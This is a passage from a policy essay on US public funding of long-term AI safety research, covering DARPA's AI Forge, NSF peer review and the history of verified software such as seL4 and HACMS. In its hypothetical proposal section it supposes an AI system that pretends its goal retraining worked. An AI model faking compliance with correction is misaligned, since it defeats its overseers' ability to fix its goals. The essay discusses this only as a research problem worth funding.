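The most serious worry is that this research will meet the military's needs but not the rest of the world's. Several of the challenges are to build safeguards that do not interfere with the mission. One of the robustness challenges concerns systems that keep learning from new data after the military has deployed them. Such systems are hard to test because their behavior may change after they pass. DARPA holds that the benefits of continual learning "outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make it secure. A funder concerned with safety in general might have first paid someone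 to study whether continual learning is a good idea.

The Department of War (2026), which DARPA belongs to, also wants to speed up the use of AI across the military. Its AI strategy of January 2026 set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader and an aggressive timeline. The strategy describes failure as something that "accelerates learning". That attitude suits a research program, where a failed experiment wastes some money, but a failed weapon could kill people. Officials under pressure to move quickly might also favor research that gets systems approved over research that finds reasons to hold them back.

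GovSignals lists thirteen government sponsors of AI Forge. NSF and CAISI are the only two outside the military and the intelligence agencies, and the government removed the word "safety" from CAISI's name in 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has since dropped the word from the name of its AI Safety Consortium too, attributing the change to the Action Plan's recommendation. The consortium, which grew to about 280 members, still has groups working on testing, risks, and chemical and biological security, so a new name doesn't always mean the work has stopped.

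The name may explain why the work survives. An administration that avoids the word "safety" has put $40 million into interpretability, control and robustness, which safety researchers had already been asking for. The people who posted Marge's letter on LessWrong welcomed the program as a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military use. Armed forces will use AI in any case, and badly controlled military systems are among the more dangerous kinds.

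Military and general needs also overlap a great deal. A commander and anyone worried about losing control of AI both want a system that follows orders, admits when it is unsure and stops when told to. DARPA's report says one aim of the control research is to lay groundwork for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems", which is very close to the definition of long-term AI safety. The second cycle continues this aim, since its control question is how people can retain authority over AI agents as the agents become more capable.

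The overlap is limited because a system can obey its operators perfectly and still harm other people, and a national security program has little reason to study harms that its sponsors don't suffer. Some of the results may also not be made public. AI Forge pays for unclassified research under open licenses, but in June DARPA asked each university whether it could also handle classified work. If later projects were classified, other developers would lose much of the benefit.

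DARPA wants the control research to produce evidence that current systems behave reliably and to lay the groundwork for future ones. It is still unknown how much of the money will go to the second, more ambitious aim. A team with twelve months and a demonstration to prepare will find evidence about current systems much easier to deliver, and a council of military users would probably prefer it too. NSF helps run the program, so its staff could help by insisting that some projects look further ahead.

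## Does proposal review reject speculative work?

If NSF's reviewers treat speculative proposals fairly, the shortage of federal grants for long-term AI safety probably reflects a shortage of good applications. If they don't, even excellent applications may have failed, and NSF would need another way to choose proposals. NSF keeps rejected proposals confidential, so outsiders can't count how many long-term AI safety proposals it has rejected and have to rely on its review criteria and studies of other fields.

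### A proposal on correcting an AI system's goals

Suppose a professor asks NSF for $750,000 over three years to study how people could correct the goals of an AI system far more capable than today's. Training might leave such a system with goals slightly different from the ones its designers intended. If the designers noticed and tried to retrain it, a system that understood what was happening could pretend the retraining had worked. The professor plans to build a mathematical model of the problem, look for conditions under which the system would accept correction, and test them on small AI agents in a simulation.

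The best argument for this project is its benefit to society, which falls under NSF's broader impacts criterion. In practice, that criterion counts for less than intellectual merit. In a survey of NSF staff reported in the National Science Board's *Policy Recommendations*, 61 percent said they gave more weight to intellectual merit and only 5 percent to broader impacts. Ninety-six percent thought it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, but only 53 percent thought so of broader impacts. The respondents were staff rather than outside reviewers, but they included people who recommend awards.

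The professor should do well on originality. The harder question is whether the plan is sound, because reviewers usually want early results as evidence that a method can work. Pennisi's *New NSF Program Supports Exploratory Research* reports that around 1990 a forest biologist, Richard Condit, asked NSF for money to study how trees in tropical forests are related. NSF told him he had a great idea but rejected the application because he couldn't prove his approach would work. Early results may be even harder to get for research on AI systems that don't exist yet.

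NSF also asks how applicants will assess success, and the professor has the same difficulty answering as the applicant with the off-switch question. Anyone could check a promise that the small agents will accept correction in nine trials out of ten, but a skeptical reviewer could call that result, or a theorem, irrelevant to a system that knows somebody is retraining it.

The program officer may also struggle to find suitable reviewers. FASEB, a federation of biology societies, reports in its *Washington Update* (2026) that NSF finds it hard to recruit reviewers for small research communities and for quickly developing technologies. Long-term AI safety has been a small field working on a quickly developing technology. By the standards of their own fields, an expert in formal proof might rightly find the mathematics thin and an expert in machine learning the experiments small.

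NSF's last question, about resources, is easier to answer, because a mathematician needs little equipment and small simulations are cheap. The professor could also make the project look more feasible by promising a definite result each year, such as a model, then a proof, then an experiment. But this would make the proposal less ambitious, and a reviewer who cared about the original problem might lose interest.

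A reviewer could raise all of these objections without being hostile to the subject. None of the five questions covers the potential harm of waiting until the system exists, although the professor can argue the point under broader impacts. An applicant in 2026 would have an easier time than one in 2014, because they could cite real failures, such as those METR investigated at OpenAI.

In an old call for proposals, *High-Risk Research in Anthropology (HRRA)*, NSF acknowledged that proposals with a high risk of failure and a large potential payoff were "less able to compete with standard research proposals". It set aside awards of up to $25,000 for them.

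### Two sets of ratings

Suppose that two of the professor's three reviewers rate the proposal Excellent and the third, who thinks the whole subject is science fiction, rates it Poor. A rival proposal to make image recognition slightly more accurate gets three ratings of Very Good. Counting Excellent as 5 and Poor as 1, the averages come out as follows, with two variations on the professor's ratings:

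| Ratings | Average | Middle rating |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent, Excellent, Poor | 3.67 | Excellent |
| Excellent, Excellent, Fair | 4.00 | Excellent |
| Excellent, Excellent, Good | 4.33 | Excellent |
| Very Good, Very Good, Very Good | 4.00 | Very Good |

If the program has enough money for every proposal that averages 3.9 or more, it funds the rival and not the professor, although two of the three experts gave the professor the highest rating available. If the skeptic had chosen Fair instead of Poor, the two proposals would have tied, and a Good would have put the professor well ahead. A single reviewer can decide the outcome for a proposal close to the funding line, though one rating seldom matters far from it. A proposal that divides experts is more exposed to this risk than one they all quite like.

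NSF's new minimum of two reviews makes the professor's application depend more on luck. If the program officer had asked only two of these three people, the application would have had a one-in-three chance of getting two Excellents, for an average of 5. Otherwise it would have averaged 3. The professor would therefore have a better chance with two reviewers than with all three, for reasons unrelated to the proposal's quality.

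Program officers don't have to follow reviewers' average rating, and most of the proposals NSF funds do not receive all Excellents, according to NSF's *Merit Review Facts*. But in 1975, by one statistical method, average ratings accounted for 92 percent of the variation in funding decisions in chemical dynamics, 70 percent in solid-state physics, and as little as 44 percent in other programs.

Recent changes could help or hurt a proposal that divides reviewers. A staff memo, NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), strongly encourages program officers to reject low-scoring proposals without a panel discussion, and ends panelists' right to ask for one. But another issue of FASEB's *Washington Update* reports that NSF wants panels to focus on proposals whose scores vary. Under that policy, the professor's supporters could argue with the skeptic. How the proposal was handled would depend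 on whether the program officer saw its ratings as low or as split.

### How often do reviewers agree?

In the best-known test of NSF's reviewers, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon (1981) had new reviewers rate 150 proposals that NSF had recently decided on, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. NSF had funded half of them. Each proposal received nearly four new reviews on average, about as many as NSF had used.

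Cole and his colleagues ranked the proposals in each field by their new average ratings. About a quarter of the proposals switched between the top and bottom halves. The researchers counted these as reversals of NSF's decision; coin tosses would have reversed half. The researchers concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on its merits and those of the applicant, and about half on "the luck of the reviewer draw".

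Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought this was exaggerated. NSF officials do not choose from a set in which exactly half the proposals will be funded, and they read the reviewers' comments as well as the ratings. In economics they also had a panel's advice, which the repeat study left out. The new reviewers knew that no money depended on their answers. Harnad preferred the correlation between the two sets of average ratings, which was between 0.60 and 0.66, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. He pointed out that NSF could raise it by using more reviewers, and he thought some disagreement among scientists was healthy.

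Average ratings are less reliable with fewer reviewers, and NSF has just reduced its minimum number. If the average ratings from two separate groups of four reviewers have a correlation of 0.60, the standard formula for averaging predicts 0.75 for groups of eight and only about 0.43 for groups of two. If ratings also follow a bell curve and NSF funds the top fifth of proposals by average rating, a second group of four would choose about half of the proposals that the first group chose. With groups of two, the overlap would fall to about 40 percent, compared with 20 percent for a lottery. These estimates are rough because program officers don't follow the averages strictly, but they suggest that success at NSF has always involved a lot of luck and now involves somewhat more.

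A study of medical research proposals found even less agreement. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) simulated the review process at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, by asking 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications. Reviewers of the same application agreed no more than chance would predict. But NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, nine of them after revision. Experts may easily tell good proposals from bad ones and still disagree about which good ones are best. An agency that rejects four proposals in five regularly has to choose among good ones.

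AI researchers have tested how consistently their own reviewers judge finished papers. For the 2014 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, and one committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. The conference accepted a little over a fifth of submissions, close to NSF's success rate for proposals. A finished paper contains results, so judging it should be easier than judging a proposal.

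Luck affects conventional proposals as well as speculative ones, and it sometimes helps a weak application. A field with many applicants will still get some good proposals funded every year, but a field with five might get no grants in an unlucky year. The studies of reviewer agreement therefore help explain why a small field could go unfunded for a long time, but they don't show that reviewers are biased against new ideas.

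### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested for that bias directly. They randomly assigned 150 short proposals for medical research to 142 researchers at a leading university. Each researcher scored 15 proposals without knowing who had written them, for a total of 2,130 evaluations. To measure novelty, the team counted how many pairs of each proposal's standard subject terms had never appeared together in the published literature.

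Highly novel proposals received lower scores. Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own specialty, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws. Because reviewers were assigned at random, the lower scores for novel proposals probably did not come from those proposals going to stricter reviewers. The reviewers may still have been right, since some combinations of ideas are new because they don't make sense.

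In a larger and more recent study, Pierre Azoulay and Wesley Greenblatt (2025) analyzed more than 100,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2015 to see whether risk affected scientists' chances of renewal. They measured risk in four ways, including whether a scientist had moved away from earlier work and whether the results were extreme successes or failures. By every measure, NIH renewed risky grants at markedly lower rates. The penalty was larger for newer areas of research and for less experienced investigators. A similar penalty could have hurt most potential applicants for federal AI safety grants in 2014, since they would have been new to the subject.

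There is also good evidence in favor of peer review. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 funded NIH grants and found that review scores predicted what researchers later produced, as Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* describes. A score one standard deviation worse (a typical amount of variation) went with 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer publications and 14 percent fewer related patents. The relationship held after Li and Agha adjusted for applicants' earlier records and institutions, so reviewers weren't merely rewarding reputation.

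This makes it hard to argue that NSF should ignore its reviewers. But Li and Agha could study only projects that NIH had funded, and a speculative proposal that was rejected has no results to count. Ferric Fang and colleagues (2016) reanalyzed the data for grants that scored in the top fifth, where most decisions are close, and found that the scores predicted later productivity poorly.

Citations may also be the wrong measure for unusual work. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan (2017) found that highly novel papers were more likely than others to become top-cited, but that this recognition came late. A study that counts citations after only a few years will make cautious reviewers look better than they are.

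### From medicine to AI

Almost all of this evidence comes from medicine. A biologist may need months of laboratory work to get preliminary results, while an AI researcher can often get them in a week on a single computer. The demand for early evidence should therefore be less of an obstacle for AI proposals about existing models than for proposals at NIH. Fast experiments are less help to a theorist studying a system that doesn't exist.

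Medical reviewers also agree that diseases such as diabetes are real and worth curing, even if they doubt that a new treatment will work. For most of the past two decades, many AI researchers thought that the problem of controlling highly capable systems was imaginary or very distant, a view that the 2009 AAAI panel reported. A reviewer with that opinion would mark down even a conventional proposal on the subject, so the penalty for long-term safety proposals was probably larger than the ones that Boudreau and Azoulay measured. It has probably shrunk by 2026, because many more researchers now take the problem seriously.

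The medical studies are also less useful here because AI research moves so fast. Li and Agha could wait decades for citations because NIH changed little in its basic way of working. In AI, a method can dominate the field and disappear within the term of one grant. Reviewers who can't predict which methods will matter in five years are likely to be worse at ranking long-term proposals than medical reviewers are at ranking medical ones, whatever their attitude to novelty.

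### Longer grants and freer choices

An agency could keep the same reviewers and change the terms of its grants. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared 73 scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on NIH. The institute funded people instead of particular projects, for at least five years. It tolerated early failure and usually renewed support once. NIH grants were shorter and more closely tied to a plan.

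The institute's scientists published an estimated 39 percent more papers than they would have otherwise, and 96 percent more that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations. They also had more flops, as one would expect from people taking bigger risks. However, the institute did not choose its scientists at random, and it may have been good at spotting people who were about to do their best work. Its generous funding may also have contributed to the results.

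The professor with the goal-correction proposal would benefit from such an arrangement, because the theory could take four years to produce anything useful. But funding people requires a way to choose them, and the institute chose scientists with outstanding records, which few people in a new field have. NSF has moved a little in this direction. *MPS Materials Research Programs (MPS Materials)*, its 2026 call for proposals in another field, invites requests for up to five years of support for ambitious work.

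The other option is to let one person overrule the reviewers' average score. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied ARPA-E, an Energy Department agency modeled on DARPA, where program directors see outside reviewers' scores but don't have to follow them. The directors tended to pick proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially when at least one reviewer thought highly of the idea. The professor's proposal, with two Excellents and a Poor, had the kind of ratings they favored.

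Goldstein and Kearney's work is the best evidence that individual managers choose differently from panels. NSF's program officers formally have a similar power, but they handle a stream of proposals from across their field, while an ARPA-E director has a specific goal and a budget to pursue it. A director also has more reason to take risks, since Congress created ARPA-E to find energy technologies that industry considered too risky.

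NIH may soon give its staff more freedom. It already discourages strict score cutoffs, which it thinks over-emphasize numbers, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). Under its August proposal, staff would no longer see exact final scores, only whether an application was "most competitive" (the top quarter), "competitive" (the next quarter) or "not discussed", as Mondaq's *End Of The Score?* (2026) explains. This would stop officials from treating a tiny difference in scores as meaningful. Applicants, though, would find it harder to tell whether they lost on scientific or political grounds, and the change wouldn't help a proposal that one terrible rating had dropped into the bottom half.

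Some funders make the final choice by lottery. Since 2022, the British Academy, which supports research in the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small grants by drawing lots among applications that its reviewers consider good enough. This protects a proposal that divides reviewers from losing narrowly to a safe one. However, a reviewer who thinks the subject is science fiction may still keep the proposal out of the lottery.

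### The National Science Board's 2007 report

The National Science Board, which governs NSF, took up the complaint about cautious reviewers in 2004, when it appointed a task force on "transformative research", meaning work driven by ideas that could radically change an important scientific concept or create a new field. After several workshops, the board published the task force's findings in *Enhancing Support of Transformative Research at the National Science Foundation* (2007).

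The Board found that such research tended to do badly when the reviewers were experts "highly invested in current paradigms", and when money was short. It also found that many scientists never sent NSF their boldest ideas, a problem that no study of ratings can detect. They had heard from colleagues that risky proposals were "dead upon arrival", or had already seen their own rejected. In fiscal 2004 NSF turned down more than $2 billion worth of highly rated proposals, so applicants with more unusual ideas had reason to be discouraged.

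The report describes how Charles Townes, a physicist at Columbia University, had spent two years on a device to produce intense beams of microwaves when two senior colleagues told him to stop wasting money. He had tenure and carried on. Two months later, in April 1954, the device worked, and it led to the laser and a Nobel Prize. The story shows that excellent scientists can be confidently wrong about a colleague's project. But an agency can't tell from it how often that happens, because people rarely write books about physicists who ignored such advice and failed.

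The Board still considered ordinary merit review sound and recommended a separate program across NSF for research that challenged accepted ideas. It wanted the program to emphasize novel, feasible ideas over results already obtained, which would have removed one of the biggest obstacles for the professor. It said the program should be treated as an experiment, but thought it was too early to recommend a way to measure success.

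It also asked private foundations how they found such work. The James S. McDonnell Foundation ran workshops on a field's assumptions, identified participants who questioned those assumptions, and helped them develop proposals with expert advisers. That approach could have suited AI safety in 2007, when the subject had hardly any applicants and no agreed methods. NSF could have brought a few interested computer scientists together before asking anyone to compete for grants.

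### EAGER grants

Program officers could already fund exploratory work without outside review. Around 1990, about the time of Condit's rejection, NSF had begun letting them award Small Grants for Exploratory Research, worth up to $50,000 for one year. By 2004 each directorate could spend up to 5 percent of its program funds on these grants, but together the directorates spent 0.5 percent, or $29.5 million. The Board suspected that the grants were too small and short, that few people applied, and that officers felt pressure to fund more of the highly rated proposals they were rejecting. Officers also used some of the money for urgent work after natural disasters.

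In 2009 NSF replaced these grants with several new types, according to Robohub's *Funding high risk proposals at the National Science Foundation*. The main one for risky research was EAGER, which offered up to $300,000 over two years. Another, RAPID, covered the urgent work. In December 2025 NSF raised the EAGER limit to $400,000.

NSF's director had urged officers to spend up to 5 percent of the agency's budget on EAGER and RAPID grants, but spending stayed low. Lang (2024), in *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation*, found that the two programs together never reached 3 percent, even in 2020, when the agency made many urgent grants for COVID-19 research. Lang runs a nonprofit that makes small research grants, so he has a stake in the idea, but his figures come from NSF's own records.

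Lang cites a 2013 evaluation of the earlier exploratory grants, in which Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander found that about one in ten led to transformative results. That rate may be high for such small sums, but judging it would require knowing the rate for ordinary grants and for the same scientists without a grant. Lang suggests hiring program managers whose only job would be to give out small, fast grants, so they wouldn't have to choose between a risky idea and a backlog of safe ones.

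The professor could use an EAGER grant to pay a doctoral student for two years, long enough to produce the preliminary results that ordinary reviewers want, such as a first theorem and some simulations. Texas A&M International University advises its researchers in *EArly-concept Grants for Exploratory Research (EAGER) at NSF* that the program officer decides, so a connection with that officer matters. This favors people who already know someone at NSF. In 2014, much of the long-term safety community worked outside universities and probably didn't know anyone there.

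In September 2025, NSF made a one-year EAGER award for work on AI security, which it described as an emerging discipline without comprehensive frameworks. The award gave the National Academy of Sciences $250,000 to hold a workshop on protecting AI systems and write a research agenda, according to NSF's *EAGER* award summary. Experts were to compare current and emerging threats, study notable successes and failures, and describe what makes an AI system secure.

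This resembles the retreat on AI risk that Stuart Russell had proposed eleven years earlier. The subject is different, because a system can be secure against theft and manipulation and still have the wrong goals. The recipient was also one of the most established scientific institutions in the United States. But NSF did use an EAGER grant to support a subject that still lacked a framework, and it could have done the same for long-term safety at any time since 2009.

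### X-Labs

NSF's most ambitious alternative is X-Labs, the $1.5 billion program for independent teams. It began in December 2025 as a plan called Tech Labs, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork* (2025) described as an initiative of $10 million to $50 million a year. Tech Labs was modeled on the focused research organization, a temporary team that builds a tool or dataset that a whole field needs. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed such organizations in 2020.

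Marblestone doesn't think committees should design such projects, and he suggests giving program managers real power to pick unusual ideas. But his nonprofit, Convergent Research, had outside experts review every organization it started, and he found their advice valuable. He cares about how a funder uses the reviews and whether the reviewers understand the kind of project they are reviewing. The skeptic who rated the professor's proposal Poor, for example, might have found a real mistake in the mathematics, and the professor would want to know about it even if the skeptic had no vote.

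The five X-Labs topics NSF has chosen so far are scientific instruments for sensing and imaging, quantum devices, AI for physical systems such as robots, computing at the limits of physics, and "From Sequence to Function". None is about AI safety, though NSF asked the public in September 2026 to suggest more topics. NSF also expects teams to take a technology from an early concept to a product that private investors will support.

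A team that wanted to build tools for looking inside AI models could make a good case for such funding, but the professor could not. Marblestone tells founders to be concrete about what they will build and warns them against proposing merely to "investigate a question", which is what the professor wants to do. X-Labs give scientists more freedom in how they work than an ordinary grant does, but they require a clearer idea of the final product. They may work well for neglected large engineering projects and do nothing for speculative theory.

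The National Science Board's more recent plans for ordinary review may matter more to the professor. Its *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026) proposes clearer guidance on how to consider novel research. The Board also wants more reviewers from industry and venture capital. People at AI companies may know more about how advanced systems fail than most professors do. But investors are used to asking when a project will make money, and a theory of correctable goals might never make any.

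### How to find out

Officials have at least shown interest in finding out whether review works. Brian Stone, who has been running NSF while it has no permanent director, promised in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (2026) that the agency would get better at measuring and improving how it evaluates research. Congress has also told NSF's technology directorate to experiment rigorously, and the Federation of American Scientists (2026) has urged the government to build testing into its grant programs.

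A researcher with access to NSF's records could count the rejected proposals on long-term AI safety in each year since 2009, note their ratings, and check how often program officers funded proposals on such work that divided reviewers. If there were only a handful of rejections, the main problem was that few people applied, but if there were hundreds with mixed ratings, reviewers would bear much more of the responsibility. The study would take months, and NSF could publish the totals without identifying anyone.

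An experiment could then measure the penalty directly. NSF would ask volunteers for 100 AI proposals, each written in two versions, one about controlling an existing model and one about controlling a much more capable future system. The methods, budget and qualifications would stay the same. Four randomly assigned reviewers would rate each version. If reviewers of the same proposal vary about as much as Cole's did, 800 reviews would be enough to detect an average difference of around 0.15 on the five-point scale. This would add little to the reviews NSF already collects every year. The reviewers would have to know they were in a study, which might make them more careful than usual.

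A large difference would show that reviewers mark down work on future systems, but they might be right to do so. To find out whether they are, NSF would have to fund projects that its usual process rejects. It could randomly assign proposals that pass a basic competence check to two tracks, one that funds those with the highest average review scores and one in which a program officer chooses freely. Independent experts would compare the results after five and ten years, without knowing which track had funded each project.

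Such a trial would need to be big, because important successes are rare. Suppose the program officers' grants led to transformative results one time in ten, the rate Wagner and Alexander reported, and the panels' grants one time in twenty. NSF would need about 435 grants in each track for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At the EAGER maximum of $400,000 each, the 870 grants would total nearly $350 million, more than a third of what CISE spends in a year. NSF would have spent much of this money on research anyway, and it could spread the grants over several years and fields.

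A trial that began in 2027 would report its ten-year results in 2037, too late for people who expect very capable AI within a few years. They would have to act on the existing evidence, which suggests that review penalizes new ideas, though probably only moderately, and that luck plays a large part in the outcome. That is enough to justify setting aside a few percent of a research budget for program officers to spend without a panel, which NSF's rules have allowed for decades.

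## What public money achieved in high-assurance computing

High-assurance computing is the closest precedent for what public funding of long-term AI safety research might achieve and how long it might take. The field builds hardware and software with strong evidence, often a mathematical proof, that they behave as specified. Governments have funded this research since the early 1970s. For most of that time few customers wanted the results, and more than thirty years passed before anyone proved that a complete, practical operating-system kernel worked correctly.

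### What it means to prove that a program works

Someone testing a program that returns the larger of two whole numbers could try 3 and 5, then 5 and 3, then two equal numbers, but could not try every pair. If the computer stores each number in 32 bits, there are about 18 quintillion pairs, and checking a billion a second would take nearly 600 years.

Formal verification uses a proof instead. Somebody writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Here it has two conditions. The result must be at least as large as both inputs, and it must equal one of them. Suppose the program's instructions are "if *a* is at least *b*, return *a*; otherwise return *b*". If *a* is at least *b*, the program returns *a*, which meets both conditions. Otherwise *b* is larger and the program returns *b*, which also meets them. Every pair of numbers falls under one of these cases, so the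 program is always right. For longer programs, researchers write the proof in a language that lets a computer check each step.

The second condition is easy to forget. Without it, a program that always returned the largest number the computer could store would satisfy the specification, and the proof would be valid. A proof also relies on assumptions, such as that the processor compares numbers correctly.

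Researchers have put much of their effort into the kernel, the core of an operating system. It controls which parts of memory each program can use, so a flaw in it can expose everything on the machine. A verified kernel comes with a proof that its code matches its specification. If such a kernel keeps programs apart, a small amount of verified code can protect a computer from a large amount of unverified code running on it.

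### Secure operating systems and the Orange Book

In the 1960s, computers began to serve several people at once. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes how this worried the US military, which wanted to keep secret files on machines shared by people with different clearances. Whenever government teams tried to break into existing systems, they succeeded. In 1972, an Air Force panel estimated that the lack of secure shared computers cost the service $100 million a year and proposed an $8 million research program.

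Researchers first had to specify what "secure" meant. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research contractor, used Air Force money to write the specification that came to dominate the field. One of its rules stops people from reading files above their clearance. Another stops a program that is reading a secret file from writing to an unclassified one, because the program might contain hidden code that copies secrets.

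These rules are simple, but real computers kept needing exceptions. The program that runs a shared printer handles documents at every level, so it has to break the rule about writing, and somebody has to prove that it won't misuse the exemption. Secrets could also leak without any program writing to a file. One program could open and close an unclassified file in a pattern, like Morse code, while another detected when the file was locked. Designers could slow these covert channels but not remove them all. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) adds that when the Naval Research Laboratory tried the Bell–LaPadula rules on military email, the system was almost unusable.

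The proofs went slowly too. SRI International, a research institute in California, began work on a Provably Secure Operating System in 1973. Its specification filled 400 pages, and after seven years the researchers suggested that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system". A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40 percent of a kernel and never finished. Specialists completed the proof of one program of more than 4,000 lines, but they verified perhaps two to six lines a day, and probably fewer than 200 people could do such work.

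Funding was also unsteady. The Air Force cut off its support in 1976. Lipner writes that some senior Air Force executives believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. DARPA and the National Security Agency kept some of the research going.

The Defense Department then switched from paying contractors to build secure systems to grading the products that computer companies sold. It published its criteria in 1983 in a document known as the Orange Book. The grades ran from D up to A1, which required a proof that a product's design followed a formal model of security. The Orange Book left out a planned higher grade, which would have required proofs about the code itself, because the methods of the time couldn't handle programs that large.

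Experts disagreed about the value of proving only a design. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built one of the main theorem provers, called it a "travesty of mathematical proof" because the program might not follow the design. Peter Neumann of SRI replied that a company would have moved on by three or four versions before anyone had proved everything, and that finding flaws in the design brought the quickest benefit.

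By Lipner's figures, the government completed 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including some of new versions of products already evaluated. Only four were at A1. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first A1 system, sold fewer than 30 units and never broke even. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s on a secure kernel for its VAX computers. A test with outside users went well, but the company canceled the product in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, saw too few buyers because customers were moving from shared computers to workstations and export rules would have blocked many foreign sales.

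MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Proofs and government evaluations took years, so the finished products were expensive and out of date. The government had, in effect, paid for the development of these systems, but agencies that had asked for strong security then waived the requirement and bought cheaper products, which kept the market small and prices high.

Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good, because it drew researchers and companies into work on features that customers never used. Companies did add ordinary protections, such as controls on who can open a file, though they might have done so anyway. His criticism applies mainly to how the government graded products. The research produced software for checking proofs, and interest in such methods outlasted the market for A1 systems. By 1995 NASA's Langley Research Center had a program to bring these methods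 to aerospace, according to a *Conference Report* from that year's meeting on computer assurance.

### The seL4 kernel

In 2009 a team in Sydney completed a correctness proof for its kernel, seL4, which the SRI and UCLA teams had failed to do for theirs. *PROMISE* (2026) describes seL4 as the first complete general-purpose kernel with a computer-checked proof that it works correctly. The team belonged to NICTA, a research center funded mainly by Australian public money. The field's best-known success therefore came 37 years after the Air Force panel reported, and was largely paid for by another government.

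The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the original proof at 200,000 lines and about 20 person-years of work. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards report in *The HACMS program* (2017) that the proof later grew to about 480,000 lines, or 48 for every line of code. They also report that the team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct, and another nine researching and improving its proof tools.

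At about the same time, the French national computing institute, INRIA, supported CompCert, a verified compiler. A compiler translates a program into instructions a processor can run. CompCert took only three person-years, which Fisher and colleagues think is partly because its specification is short, requiring that the translated program do what the original did. Nobody can describe a kernel's correct behavior so briefly. So even for ordinary software, the difficulty of defining "correct" affected how much work the proof took.

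CompCert also showed how far a proof can be trusted. John Regehr and his colleagues tested compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs in total. The few in CompCert came from a part the proof did not cover and from a mistaken description of the hardware. In about six years of processor time, they found no errors in the verified core like those they had found in every other compiler.

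The verified seL4 was still fast enough to be practical. It took 227 processor cycles to pass a message between two programs, compared with 206 for an unverified competitor. Work on its verification has continued. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), one speaker reports that engineers recently extended the security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors. Another describes continuing efforts to prove that seL4 can stop programs from leaking information through timing, a form of the covert channel problem that designers in the 1970s failed to solve.

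### HACMS and the helicopter

DARPA provided the most dramatic evidence that verification could protect a real machine. Kathleen Fisher, a programming-language researcher, became a program manager there in 2011. She knew about seL4 and CompCert and wanted to extend their methods to other operating-system software. Iskander (2018) reports in *Professor Kathleen Fisher* that she chose to focus on vehicles after learning that Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage had broken into a car's computers remotely.

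Her program, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), ran in three 18-month phases. It began with a red team of professional hackers, who had six weeks with each vehicle's documents and source code and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines of code. They proved that it was free of a large class of memory errors that hackers exploit. They also proved that it would ignore any message without the right credentials and would eventually act on any properly formed message it received from the real operator. The red team spent another six weeks on the new version, again with access to all the source code, and could not break in.

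The second phase had a harder test. Replacing all the software on an existing aircraft is seldom practical, so the researchers used seL4 to divide a computer into two compartments, one for the verified flight communications and one for an ordinary Linux system running a camera. They then gave the red team complete control of the Linux side. The red team destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was flying, but couldn't escape their compartment or disturb the flight.

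Boeing engineers did the same for the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots, and the red team failed there too. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled. In the last phase, the researchers added verified software that kept the helicopter inside a permitted area even if a maintenance worker had secretly loaded malicious code.

Fisher and colleagues helped run HACMS, so they have an interest in its reputation, but attacks by outside hackers with generous access are a good test. However, the red team could not tamper with the hardware, which everyone assumed worked as designed. Jamming the radio could still cut off the operator. Fisher told Iskander in 2018 that the methods worked only up to about 100,000 lines of code. The proofs also would not have stopped an authorized operator from flying the helicopter into a crowd.

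### After HACMS

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which made Fisher its chief executive in 2026, reports that DARPA named HACMS its most influential program of the decade and that some of the world's largest technology companies now follow the program's approach. Amazon's cloud business is one well-known user of formal methods. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues hoped military agencies would start requiring proofs when buying equipment, which would push contractors to learn the methods and then use them in civilian products such as pacemakers.

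More than a decade after the red team failed to hack the quadcopter, DARPA is still trying to persuade the military services to use formal methods. MeriTalk reports that the agency set up a program with each service for this purpose. As one demonstration, the Air Force is refitting its MQ-9 Reaper drone, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With Improving, Strengthening DoD Cybersecurity* (2025). On its page about the program, DARPA notes that many of its tools have already moved to the services but calls for "urgent, broad adoption".

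Fisher gave Iskander two reasons why companies hold back on security spending. When somebody breaks into insecure software, the customers usually pay for the damage, not the company that sold it. Managers also want a figure for the risk before they spend money, and nobody knows how to calculate one. Supporters of federal AI safety grants describe the same public-goods problem, but in computer security the damage from failures is already visible.

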